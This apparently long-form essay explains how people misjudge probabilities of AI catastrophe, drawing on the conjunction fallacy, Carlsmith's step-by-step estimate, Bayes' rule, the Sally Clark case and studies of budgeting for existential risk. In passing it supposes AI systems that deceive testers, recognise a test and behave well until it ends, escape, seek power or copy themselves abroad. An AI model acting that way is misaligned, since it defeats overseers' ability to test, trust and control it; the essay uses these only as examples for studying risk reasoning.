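Detail can change how large a risk seems even when nobody mentions a number. Tversky and Kahneman's best-known demonstration, from 1983, describes a woman called Linda who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. In one version, 85% of 142 students said that Linda was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy, and the Istanbul forecasts about Poland showed the same pattern. The fuller description fits Linda better, and people seem to judge probability partly by how well a description fits.

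Some psychologists object that people may take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", or assume that "bank teller" means one who isn't a feminist. Counting cases makes the question harder to misread. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of people gave a higher figure for the second. When they asked other people how many of 100 men fell into each category, only 25% made this mistake.

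People can commit the same fallacy when they judge a story about AI catastrophe. "An AI system hides its aims, copies itself abroad and releases an engineered virus" describes only one way that AI could kill most of humanity, but each step makes the next more believable. Someone who becomes more worried after reading such a story could be making a mistake, or could have learned about a danger they had never considered. To tell which, a researcher could ask how likely AI is to kill most of humanity, both before and after the person reads the story, and how likely the story itself is. The answers break the rule only if they give the story a higher probability than AI killing most of humanity in any way.

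In 1994, Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a broader account of detail, called support theory. They suggested that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, written s, which is the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is then:

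P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Listing ways A could happen tends to raise s(A), because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes the possibilities more vivid. Suppose "an AI catastrophe" has a support of 1 for some voter and "no AI catastrophe" has a support of 99. The voter will judge the risk to be 1%. If a pollster instead describes the same event as "an AI catastrophe caused by an engineered virus, a cyberattack, a war or anything else", and its support rises to 3, the voter will judge the risk to be 3 / (3 + 99), or about 2.9%.

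The effect is usually stronger when people judge each possibility separately. Tversky and Koehler asked students about the cause of a random American's death. Students gave natural causes together an average probability of 58%. But when students gave separate probabilities for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the averages added up to 73%. If a pollster asks separately about extinction from AI-designed viruses, AI-run wars and AI takeovers, the total may also exceed the answer to a single question about extinction from AI. Neither figure is obviously the right one.

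Listing the ways an event could happen doesn't always make it seem more likely. In 2004, Steven Sloman and colleagues found that listing atypical examples can make people judge an event less likely, perhaps because the list draws attention away from more likely examples. A campaign that mentions only the strangest AI scenarios could therefore make AI catastrophe seem less likely.

Giving each possibility a number can also reverse the effect. In *The Unlikelihood Effect*, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) told 376 people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Participants then marked how likely infection seemed on an unnumbered scale, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100.

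| What people read, besides the 58% total | Average rating |
|---|---|
| One kind of flea causes the infection | 56 |
| Seven kinds of flea cause it | 61 |
| Seven kinds cause it, each with its own small probability | 48 |

People seem to have taken the small probabilities as reasons to think infection was unlikely, even though they could see the total. In another experiment, some people read that a medicine caused headaches in 70% of users through one protein. Others read that it also caused headaches in a further 0.001% through a second protein. The second group thought a headache was less likely, although the total risk was slightly higher.

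These probabilities were all large, so nobody knows whether the effect extends to tiny ones. If it does, a government report that estimates the risk from each kind of AI catastrophe could leave readers less worried than one that gives only the total.

### Multiplying the steps

Another kind of breakdown divides a single path to catastrophe into steps and multiplies their probabilities. In 2021, Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, used this method to estimate the risk that AI systems would permanently take power away from humanity by 2070. He called this outcome an existential catastrophe, although most people could survive it.

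Each of Carlsmith's probabilities is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened, as the multiplication rule requires. The middle column of the table gives Carlsmith's figures, and the other two show the results if each of the first five probabilities is 10 percentage points lower or higher.

| Step | Lower | Carlsmith | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People become able to build AI systems that plan and act with great skill | 55% | 65% | 75% |
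| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Some systems seek power in very damaging ways | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six steps** | **1.8%** | **5.1%** | **12.0%** |

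Few people could say confidently whether the third step has a probability of 40% or 50%, yet moving five steps from the low column to the high one multiplies the final answer by nearly seven. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Estimates from reviewers of the argument varied far more. The philosopher David Thorstad put the risk at 0.00002%, while Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI, put it above 75%, more than three million times as high.

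Dividing a story into enough steps can make almost any risk look tiny, even when the guess for each step is moderate. With 20 steps at a 50% chance each, the overall probability is less than one in a million. At 60% each, it is about 1 in 27,000, which is 38 times as high.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the misuse of this method the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example is from August 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to become the Republican nominee for president. A 50% chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance overall, and Trump won the nomination. Success at one stage was good evidence that Trump would succeed at the next, and it is easy to underestimate how much this should raise the later probabilities. Trump's win alone doesn't prove that the 2% estimate was wrong, since 2% events do happen.

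People can greatly underestimate a risk if they multiply the chances of its steps without accounting for an unknown fact that affects all of them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that advanced AI is hard to control. If it is hard to control, each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is easy to control, each has a 10% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the six together gives 1.6%. The correct answer is half of 0.9^6 plus half of 0.1^6, or about 27%, which is 17 times higher.

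People may also be reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%. If six steps each have a 99% chance, the total is 94%, but someone who considers it arrogant to go above 90% on any step will get 53%. Some steps may also be unnecessary. For example, an AI system that nobody intended to release could escape, so a catastrophe wouldn't require anyone to have a strong incentive to use it. Multiplying the steps gives the risk from only one path, and other paths would add to the total. For such reasons, Soares and others argued that Carlsmith's approach tends to underestimate the risk.

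Still, multiplying the probabilities of the steps corrects a real mistake. In a 1973 experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, people preferred betting on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red to betting on a single draw with a 50% chance. The seven draws succeed 48% of the time. People apparently start from the high chance of each draw and don't reduce it enough. A reader who finds every step of an AI scenario likely may conclude in the same way that the whole scenario is likely.

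Breaking the risk into steps also helps people find where they disagree. Two legislators who put the overall risk at 1% and 20% might discover that they differ only over whether unsafe systems would look attractive enough to use, which further research could help settle. And if someone's overall estimate is 5% but their own steps multiply to 1%, their estimates are inconsistent. The rules of probability don't determine which figure to change. The person may have been swayed by a good story when giving 5%, or may have been too cautious and set the probability of each step too low.

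### One risk in five wordings

Suppose a new AI system has a constant 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe, twice the risk of the system it replaces. All five of these descriptions are accurate.

| Description | Likely effect on readers |
|---|---|
| "A 0.01% chance each year" | Probably seems smallest, because percentages tend to seem less risky than ratios |
| "A 1-in-10,000 chance each year" | The 1-in-X effect may make it seem somewhat larger |
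| "A 100-in-a-million chance each year" | Ratio bias could make it seem larger than 1 in 10,000, but the 1-in-X effect works the other way |
| "About a 1% chance over the next century" | The longer period probably makes it seem larger |
| "Double the yearly risk of the old system, which was 1 in 20,000" | The doubling draws attention and may cause more alarm than the increase of 1 in 20,000 would |

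These predictions come from studies of other risks, mostly larger ones, and nobody appears to have tested all five descriptions on the same AI risk. If the predictions are right, the system's developer would do best with the first description and a group campaigning against the system with the fourth or fifth.

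## Do people draw the right conclusion from a warning sign?

People will probably hear about warning signs of an AI catastrophe, such as a system that deceived its testers, long before experts agree on how likely a catastrophe is. They will then have to decide how much more worried to be. Jurors face a similar problem when they judge how much a blood or DNA match adds to the case against a defendant.

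Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, describe a conversation with an experienced American prosecutor about a defendant who shared a blood type with the criminal. The blood type was found in 10% of people. The prosecutor reasoned that an innocent person would have a 10% chance of matching, so the defendant had a 90% chance of being guilty. Thompson and Schumann called this the prosecutor's fallacy, which means mistaking the probability of the evidence if a claim is false for the probability that the claim is false given the evidence.

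Suppose every lawyer owns a briefcase, but only one in ten people does. Lawyers are rare, so most people with briefcases aren't lawyers, and it would be a mistake to conclude that a man with a briefcase has a 90% chance of being one.

For the defendant, the right answer depends on the other evidence. If that evidence gives a 20% chance of guilt, then out of 100 defendants in the same position, 20 are guilty, and all 20 match. Of the 80 innocent defendants, 8 match by chance. So 20 of the 28 defendants who match, or 71%, are guilty.

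Thompson and Schumann heard the opposite mistake from a defence lawyer, who reasoned that if 1% of people have the criminal's blood type, then 10,000 people in a city of a million have it, so a match proves almost nothing. But hardly any of those 10,000 people are suspects. A match that rules out 99% of the population greatly strengthens the case against someone already under suspicion. Defence lawyers have also used the prosecutor's fallacy to argue for innocence, according to *The Prosecutor’s Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025).

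### Too much weight or too little

Thompson and Schumann tested 144 students with a story in which a suspect's hair matched a hair found inside a robber's ski mask. Half read that an innocent suspect would have only a 2% chance of matching. The rest read that 2% of people would match, or about 20,000 in a city of a million.

Of the students who read about the innocent suspect, 22% put the chance of guilt at exactly 98%, as the prosecutor's fallacy implies. Only 4% of those who read about the 20,000 people did so. The average estimate of guilt was 72% in the first group and 53% in the second, although both groups had the same information.

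Most students gave the match too little weight. Before they heard about the hair, their average estimate of guilt was 25%. Given each student's starting point, the match should have raised the average to 93%, but the average rose to only 63%. The wording that encouraged the prosecutor's fallacy therefore brought the average closer to the right answer.

The fallacy caused only a small error in this case because 98% is close to 93%. The error is much larger when the starting probability is low. If the suspect had started with a 1-in-1,000 chance of guilt, the same match would have raised it to about 5%, but the fallacy would still have given 98%.

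In a second experiment, 73 students read about a murder. A detective had put a suspect's chance of guilt at 10%, then learned that the suspect shared the killer's blood type, which 1% of people have. The students read both mistaken arguments. The prosecutor's convinced 29% and the defence lawyer's 68%, while only 22% recognised that both were wrong. The match should have raised the detective's estimate to 92%, but the students' average answer was 28%. *Probabilistic scientific evidence* reports two more mock-jury studies in which people underused such evidence and did not commit the prosecutor's fallacy.

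So nonexperts might overreact to a warning about AI, but these experiments give at least as much reason to expect them to underreact. They may also fail to ask for the information they need. Thompson and Schumann describe research in which people judged whether a man was a professor or a business executive, given that he belonged to the "Bears Club". Most wanted to know what percentage of professors were members, but only half wanted to know the percentage of executives, which matters just as much. Similarly, a voter who hears that a dangerous AI system would deceive its testers should ask how often a harmless one would. When the researchers supplied both percentages, most people used both and adjusted their judgments in the right direction.

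### The Sally Clark case

In 1999, an English jury convicted Sally Clark, a solicitor, of murdering her two baby sons. The paediatrician Roy Meadow, a prosecution witness, cited an estimate that a baby in a family like the Clarks' had a 1-in-8,543 chance of cot death, the sudden death of a baby for no known reason. He multiplied that figure by itself to get a 1-in-73-million chance of two cot deaths. According to the 2003 appeal judgment, Meadow compared this to backing an 80-to-1 horse in the Grand National and winning four years running.

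Multiplying the figure by itself was unjustified because, as the Royal Statistical Society (2001) pointed out, cot deaths in the same family may not be independent. Shared genes or conditions at home could make a second death much more likely after a first. Cosmos' *Meadow’s law and bad statistics* reports an estimate that the risk is about ten times higher in a family that has already lost a baby this way. That alone would change 1 in 73 million to about 1 in 7.3 million.

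The 1-in-8,543 figure was uncertain. *Statement of Professor A. P. Dawid*, which the statistician wrote for Clark's appeal, estimated that the true rate could easily be three times as high, because so few of the cot deaths behind the figure were in families like the Clarks'. Dawid thought it would be hard to rule out that the chance of two cot deaths was 1 in a million or even higher.

The other mistake was the prosecutor's fallacy, which correcting the multiplication would not have fixed. Some newspapers reported 1 in 73 million as the chance that the deaths were accidental. But two murders in one family are also extremely rare. Dawid applied Meadow's method to the number of babies murdered in England and Wales and put the chance of two such murders at about 1 in 2 billion, which by the newspapers' logic would nearly prove Clark innocent.

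Dawid used invented numbers to show how to compare the two explanations. In his example, out of 150 million families like the Clarks, 30 lose two babies to cot death and 10 lose two babies to murder. Clark's family must be one of these 40, so without any other evidence, the chance of murder is 10 in 40, or 25%. If the medical findings are five times as likely after murder as after cot death, the 10 murder cases count as 50 against the 30 cot death cases. The chance of murder is then 50 in 80, or about 63%.

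The court quashed Clark's convictions in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed test results suggesting that Harry might have died from an infection. The judges also said that the appeal would probably have succeeded on the statistics alone. The trial judge had warned the jury not to convict on statistics, but the appeal judges suspected that the horse-racing comparison had affected the jurors anyway.

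Someone could make both mistakes about AI. Suppose two alarms each go off for 1 in 1,000 safe systems, and both go off for a new system. A critic might multiply the two figures to get 1 in a million and conclude that the system is almost certainly dangerous. But a single harmless quirk might set off both alarms. And if dangerous systems are very rare, the new system could still be more likely to be a safe one with this quirk than a dangerous one.

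### Wording that brings other people to mind

Jonathan Koehler, a researcher on decision-making, tested whether the wording of a DNA match affects jurors. Newswise's *Conviction or acquittal* explains that some mock jurors heard the defendant's chance of matching by coincidence as a percentage, such as 0.1%. Others heard an equivalent frequency, such as 1 in 1,000, in wording that drew attention to other people who would match. Times Higher Education reports that 56% of those who heard the percentage thought the defendant was 99% likely to be the source of the DNA, compared with only 10% of those who heard the frequency.

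The wording also seems to affect verdicts. In *The persuasive powers of DNA*, Lincoln, Southerland and Jarrett-Luck gave each of 200 students one of five versions of a murder case. Students were more likely to convict when they read "0.1%" in a statement about the defendant than when they read "1 in 1,000" in a statement about a wider group.

One explanation is that people doubt a match more when they can easily imagine someone else who would match (*‘The Innocent v The Fickle Few’* calls this exemplar-cueing theory). Another possibility is the 1-in-X effect. If "1 in 1,000" makes a coincidence seem more likely than "0.1%" does, it should also make guilt seem less likely. These experiments can't separate the two explanations, because the researchers changed the number format and the sentence's focus at the same time.

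Which wording leads to better judgments depends on how rare the match is. If 1 in 1,000 people match, about 1,000 people in a city of a million do, and jurors would need strong additional evidence to be 99% sure. If only 1 in a billion match, probably nobody else in the city does. Jurors could then reasonably be 99% sure, although they should still consider whether the laboratory made a mistake.

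An AI company could influence readers in the same way. "There is a 0.1% chance that a safe system would set off this alarm" makes the alarm sound reliable, while "One in every 1,000 safe systems sets off this alarm" makes readers think of false alarms.

### The same alarm with different base rates

The rule for combining a warning sign with what someone believed beforehand is called Bayes' rule. Write P(danger) for the probability that a system is dangerous before anyone tests it. This is the base rate, meaning how common danger is before anyone considers the particular evidence. The vertical bar means "given", so P(alarm | danger) is the probability that a dangerous system sets off the alarm. Then:

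P(danger | alarm) = P(alarm | danger) × P(danger) / [P(alarm | danger) × P(danger) + P(alarm | safe) × P(safe)]

The fraction is the probability of a true alarm divided by the probability of any alarm, true or false. Someone who commits the prosecutor's fallacy skips this calculation and instead subtracts P(alarm | safe) from 1.

The rule is easier to follow with counts. Suppose there are 10,000 AI systems, of which 10 are dangerous. A test flags 9 of the 10 dangerous systems and 5% of the 9,990 safe ones, which is about 500. So the test flags about 509 systems, and only 9 of them are dangerous. Now suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 systems are dangerous and the test is just as accurate.

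| | 10 dangerous systems | 1,000 dangerous systems |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, fails the test | 9 | 900 |
| Safe, fails the test | 500 | 450 |
| **Chance that a system that fails is dangerous** | **1.8%** | **67%** |
| Dangerous, passes the test | 1 | 100 |
| Safe, passes the test | 9,490 | 8,550 |
| **Chance that a system that passes is dangerous** | **0.01%** | **1.2%** |

In both cases, someone who committed the prosecutor's fallacy would say that because only 5% of safe systems fail, a system that fails has a 95% chance of being dangerous.

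People can commit the same fallacy when a test result is reassuring. A company might say that a dangerous system would pass the test only 10% of the time, and that its own system passed. It would be wrong to conclude that the system has a 10% chance of being dangerous. The true chance is 0.01% in one column of the table and 1.2% in the other. But if 9,000 of the 10,000 systems were dangerous, 900 of them and 950 safe ones would pass, so a system that passed would still have a 49% chance of being dangerous.

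People who disagree about the base rate should therefore draw different conclusions from the same warning. A dangerous system is 18 times as likely to fail this test as a safe one (90% against 5%), so after a failure, anyone should multiply their odds that the system is dangerous by 18. A legislator who starts at a probability of 0.1% should move to 1.8%, and one who starts at 10% should move to 67%. The gap between them grows from about 10 percentage points to 65, and each may suspect the other of ignoring the evidence even though both have responded correctly.

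More evidence would eventually bring the two legislators' estimates together. If the system failed two more tests of the same accuracy, they should rise to 85% and 99.8%, provided the failures don't all come from the same harmless quirk.

Bayes' rule can also be used to check whether someone's estimates are coherent. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% beforehand, accepts the test's error rates and then says 50% after a failed test has contradicted themselves.

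### Counting cases

Natural frequencies are counts of cases from one population, like the 9 dangerous systems among the 509 that failed the test. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, tested whether they help by giving 60 Austrian students 15 problems, most about things like medical tests and accidents. Each student solved every problem twice, a week apart, once with probabilities and once with natural frequencies. Students used Bayes' rule correctly in 16% or 28% of the problems with probabilities and in 46% or 50% of those with natural frequencies, depending on how much information the problem gave.

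The most common mistake in the students' notes was to multiply the base rate by the test's success rate and ignore false alarms. In the AI example with 10 dangerous systems, this gives 0.1% × 90%, or 0.09%. A person who made this mistake would consider a system slightly safer after it failed the test than before. Other students took the success rate as the answer (90% in this example) or subtracted the false alarm rate from it (85%). The correct answer is 1.8%, so a nonexpert's estimate could easily be too low or too high.

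Gigerenzer and Hoffrage also describe a shortcut for rare events. If a test detects most dangerous cases but most of its alarms are false, dividing the base rate by the false alarm rate gives approximately the probability that an alarm is real. In the AI example, 0.1% divided by 5% is 2%, close to the correct 1.8%. The shortcut fails when danger is common, since a 10% base rate divided by 5% would give 200%.

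Later research suggests a smaller benefit than in the 1995 experiment. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) presented an early version of an analysis combining many such studies. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) reports that in the full version, published in 2017, about 4% of people solved the problems when given probabilities and 24% when given natural frequencies. The format therefore helps about one person in five, and about three quarters still get the answer wrong when they use it.

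Some groups do better. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, natural frequencies raised medical students' correct answers from 7% to 45%. In *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, they raised managers' correct answers from 20% to 39%. Showing the same counts in a tree diagram can help further. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, 42% of answers were correct with natural frequencies in text and 60% with the tree.

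Weber and colleagues found that many people given natural frequencies convert the counts back into probabilities and then make mistakes in the harder calculation. In *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, a study of 342 students, Chapman and Liu (2009) found that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were already good with numbers.

These figures may understate how useful the format would be to a voter. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage counted an answer as correct only if it was accurate to the nearest percentage point or so and the student's notes showed a valid method. A voter who says 5% instead of 1.8% is wrong but still understands that most alarms are false.

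Teaching people to convert probabilities into counts themselves can have a larger effect. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes a study of 160 gynaecologists in which 21% could work out what a positive mammogram meant before training in natural frequencies, and 87% could afterwards. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, describe a one-hour class for medical students. Two months later, 47% of those who had learned natural frequencies solved the problems, compared with 16% of those who had learned the formula. Legislators and jurors could take such a class, though voters won't.

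### Why counting helps

Psychologists disagree about why natural frequencies work. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argue that people evolved to learn from cases they met one at a time, so their minds handle counts better than percentages. They compare the mind to a calculator designed for Arabic numerals, which would fail if given Roman ones. Others favour the "nested sets" explanation, in which counts help only because they show which groups contain which others. For example, a reader can see that the 9 dangerous systems are part of the 509 that failed, and that the 509 are part of the 10,000.

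The evidence doesn't clearly favour either side. Fenwick and colleagues describe an experiment where students trained with chances did about as well as those trained with frequencies, as long as both had diagrams. This supports the nested sets explanation. But in two other training studies, people who had learned to use natural frequencies remembered the method better than those who had learned the formula, as Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's theory predicts. The two explanations also overlap, since both hold that counts make the calculation simpler. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* offers a related explanation, that people succeed when a problem takes few steps and the question is in the same form as the data.

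Not every count is a natural frequency. A company might announce that its test catches 90 of every 100 dangerous systems and wrongly flags 5 of every 100 safe ones. These counts come from two separate groups, so a reader can't tell how many dangerous systems there are for each safe one. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage predicted that figures like these would help no more than percentages do.

Natural frequencies may also be the wrong choice for some questions about AI. Fenwick and colleagues describe a study in which people judged how likely two things were to occur together, such as having breast cancer and testing positive for it. Participants were more accurate with probabilities than with natural frequencies in three of the five displays the researchers tried. Someone estimating the chance that an AI system is both dangerous and widely used might therefore do better with percentages.

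### Where there are no cases to count

Doctors can find the base rate for breast cancer by counting patients, but nobody can find one for dangerous AI systems this way because people disagree about which systems to count. Someone who includes every AI system ever built will conclude that the base rate is tiny, while someone who thinks only far more capable systems could be dangerous has no cases to count.

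The error rates of a real test would also be uncertain. A developer could estimate the false alarm rate by testing systems that everyone accepts as safe, but it couldn't measure how often the test misses catastrophic systems because it has none to test. If a dangerous system could recognise the test and behave well until it was over, it might pass every time, and a pass would then be no reason for reassurance.

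An invented population can still teach people how the reasoning works, since many of the problems in these experiments were invented too. But readers could easily mistake an assumption like "10 in 10,000 systems" for a finding, because it sounds like an actual count. Showing two base rates side by side, as in the table above, makes this mistake less likely.

Counts can also help people find out why they disagree. Two legislators who react differently to the same failed test can ask each other how many out of 100 safe systems would fail it, and how many out of 100 dangerous ones. If their answers are similar, they disagree about how common dangerous systems are.

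## Do people choose sensibly when a catastrophe is very unlikely?

Legislators who agree on how likely a catastrophe is still have to decide how much to spend on preventing it. They would usually start with the expected loss, which is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the number of deaths it would cause. Suppose a country has a 1-in-10 chance of a flood that would kill 1,000 people and a 1-in-10,000 chance of an epidemic that would kill 8 million. The expected loss is 100 deaths from the flood and 800 from the epidemic. By this measure, halving the epidemic risk is worth eight times as much as halving the flood risk, even though the epidemic will almost certainly never happen.

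Governments can use expected losses to decide how much to spend on reducing a risk. US regulators commonly value preventing one expected death at about $13 million. A law that cut the risk of human extinction by 1 in a million would prevent about 340 expected deaths among Americans, so it would be worth up to about $4.4 billion to the US, without counting people abroad or not yet born.

Not everyone accepts expected loss as the right guide. *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes a donor choosing between a charity that will certainly save one person and one with a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The riskier charity saves ten people on average, but 99 times out of 100 it saves nobody. Hansson (2005) points out in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* that a 1-in-1,000 risk of 1,000 deaths has the same expected loss as a 1-in-10 risk of 10 deaths, yet people can have moral reasons to consider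 one worse. Advocates of precaution would give priority to preventing the larger, less likely accident.

Someone who doesn't minimize expected loss may therefore just have different values. To find out whether people are making a mistake, a researcher needs to give them a goal and see how well they pursue it.

### Dividing a budget among threats to humanity

In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked American adults to imagine running an organisation that tries to prevent human extinction. Participants had $100 million to divide among three independent threats. For each threat, they saw the probability of disaster and how much spending the whole budget on it would reduce that probability. Their goal was to minimise the chance that any of the three disasters would happen.

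Humanity has to survive every threat, so its overall chance of survival is the product of the separate chances. This means that a small improvement in the chance of surviving one threat can help more than a large improvement for another. If humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one threat and a 40% chance of surviving another, its chance of surviving both is 1.6%. Raising the 40% by 40 percentage points, to 80%, would double the overall chance to 3.2%, but raising the 4% by just 5 points, to 9%, would increase it to 3.6%.

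In general, write s for the chance of surviving a threat with no extra spending, a for the amount that the whole budget would add to that chance, and v for the share of the budget that the threat receives. The overall chance of survival is then:

(s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × (s₃ + a₃v₃)

Elga and colleagues proved that the best way to divide the money depends only on each threat's ratio s/a. Threats with a lower ratio should get more, and those with a high enough ratio should get nothing. Here is an example with a budget of $100 million.

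| Threat | Survival with no spending | Survival with the whole budget | Ratio s/a | Best amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 60% | 0.5 | $80 million |
| B | 44% | 84% | 1.1 | $20 million |
| C | 80% | 90% | 8 | Nothing |

This division raises the chance of surviving all three threats from 7% to 22%. Splitting the money equally would raise it to only 16%.

Participants tended to spread their money too evenly across the threats. On a scale where putting everything into one threat scores 0 and an equal three-way split scores 1.10, the best divisions averaged 0.83 and the participants' averaged 1.03. But Elga and colleagues seem to have calculated the participants' score from the average division for each problem. Like the average insurance bid, that average could hide opposite choices by different people.

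People also paid too little attention to how dangerous each threat was to begin with. Elga and colleagues described how people divided the money using a formula with one weight for how much the money would help and another for the existing chance of survival. Participants' weight on how much the money would help was about 80% of the weight that best fit the ideal divisions, but their weight on the existing chance of survival was only about 27% of the ideal.

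Elga and colleagues tested whether clearer wording would help by giving the same problems to two new groups. One group read how much the money would increase the chance of avoiding each disaster, instead of how much it would reduce the chance of the disaster. The other group also saw how many times larger the whole budget would make each chance of survival, which is most of the calculation they needed. Neither version improved people's choices, and the weight they gave to the existing chance of survival fell to about a tenth of what it should have been.

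The extra number may have made the task more confusing, since 59% of those who saw it failed a check question, compared with about a third in the other versions. Elga and colleagues excluded everyone who failed, which left 2,072 of the roughly 3,600 people they recruited. The mistakes they report therefore come from the people who understood the task best.

The habit of spreading money evenly may come from real life, where the first million dollars spent on a problem often does more good than the hundredth. In the experiment, every dollar spent on a given threat helped equally. Elga and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and that policymakers might do better than the public.

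None of the disasters in this experiment had a tiny probability. If humanity has a better than 99% chance of surviving each threat, it hardly matters which threat is more dangerous to begin with, and a planner can fund whatever reduces risk the most per dollar. Participants were fairly good at that. Splitting the money evenly would still be a serious mistake. If spending the whole budget on one threat would cut its risk by 1 in 1,000, and spending it on either of two others would cut that threat's risk by 1 in a million, an equal split would achieve only about a third of the possible reduction.

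Ignoring the existing danger is a bigger mistake for pessimists. A pessimist might give humanity a 50% chance of surviving AI and a 99% chance of surviving pandemics. They should then value a one-percentage-point increase in the first chance about twice as much as the same increase in the second, because preventing a pandemic achieves little if AI then kills everyone.

Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each labelled with how much it would reduce the overall risk, so that they don't have to compare projects one at a time. The researchers haven't tested this yet.

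### How bad is extinction?

People who agree on the probability of a catastrophe may still disagree about how bad it would be. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to rank three outcomes, adapted from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst.

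Schubert and colleagues then asked these people whether the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying was greater than the difference between 80% and 100% dying. Parfit thought the difference between near-extinction and extinction was much greater, because only extinction rules out recovery. Most participants disagreed. The table shows how many shared Parfit's view in several versions of the question.

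| What people read | British participants | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills humans | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| It makes humans sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| It kills humans, with a reminder to consider the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| It kills humans, and any survivors' descendants will have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

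The majority's answer to the basic question is coherent. In a world of 8 billion people, the near-extinction catastrophe kills 6.4 billion and extinction kills another 1.6 billion, so anyone who counts only the deaths of people now alive should think losing the first 80% is worse than losing the remaining 20%. They should also worry more about a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 80% of humanity (6.4 million expected deaths) than about a 1-in-2,000 chance of extinction (4 million).

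But many people don't seem to have a settled view. Participants could easily have worked out for themselves that extinction would leave humanity with no future, yet being reminded of it doubled the share who agreed with Parfit. The reminder covered only one side, though, and a reminder about the victims' suffering might have had the opposite effect. Even with the reminder, half of the British participants and most of the Americans disagreed with Parfit.

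Schubert and colleagues also put the basic question to people who considered reducing existential risk their most important cause. Of the 28 who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, 24 agreed with Parfit. A campaigner and a voter may therefore disagree about how much to spend on AI safety even if they agree on the probability of catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates that at least 10^16 people could live in the future. If so, a 1-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of 10 billion future lives, which is more than the number of people alive today. A voter who counts only present people would calculate an expected loss of 8,000 lives.

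### Punishing companies for doing the calculation

A company can use expected loss to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost, but jurors may punish it for doing so. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after a fuel tank fire badly burned six people in a car. The jury had seen a 1973 memo in which a company engineer valued a human life at $200,000 and estimated that deaths in such fires cost about $2.40 per car. A judge later reduced the punitive damages to about $1.1 billion.

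The economist Kip Viscusi tested this reaction in a study published in 2000. Nearly 500 jury-eligible adults read about companies that had decided against a safety improvement. The mock jurors tended to punish a company more severely if it had weighed the cost of the improvement against the expected deaths. They also tended to award higher damages when the company had placed a higher value on each life.

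Jurors might reasonably think a company that knowingly accepts deaths to save money is worse than one that never considered the danger. It is much harder to justify punishing a company more for putting a higher value on life, because such a company will pay for more safety improvements. Anchoring may explain this result. A juror who has just read that a life is worth $4 million may think a punishment has to be much larger to have any effect.

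These reactions give companies a reason not to estimate their risks. Suppose an AI developer writes down a 1-in-100,000 chance that its next system will kill everyone, and releases the system anyway. That estimate implies 80,000 expected deaths, and a lawyer could read it out in court. The lawyer would have no such estimate to use against a developer that never made one, even if that developer's system were more dangerous.

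Courts may soon face questions like these. In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, seeking to block further development of the most advanced AI models. According to Claims Journal, the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Judges usually decide such claims without a jury, so Viscusi's results may be a better guide to later lawsuits over specific harms.

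### Expecting extinction but voting on something else

Voters seem to do the opposite of Viscusi's jurors. Many say the danger is great but give it little weight. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, held from May 29 to June 3. In the poll, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction was likely and left AI out of their top two.

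These figures imply that roughly 7% of voters who expected AI to end humanity put AI in their top two priorities (about 2% of all voters), compared with about 5% of other voters. Rounding makes these numbers imprecise, but expecting extinction seems to have had almost no connection with making AI a priority.

This breaks no rule of probability, although it looks incoherent. The probability a person gives to extinction can conflict with their list of priorities only in combination with their other beliefs, such as when the extinction would happen and whether governments could prevent it.

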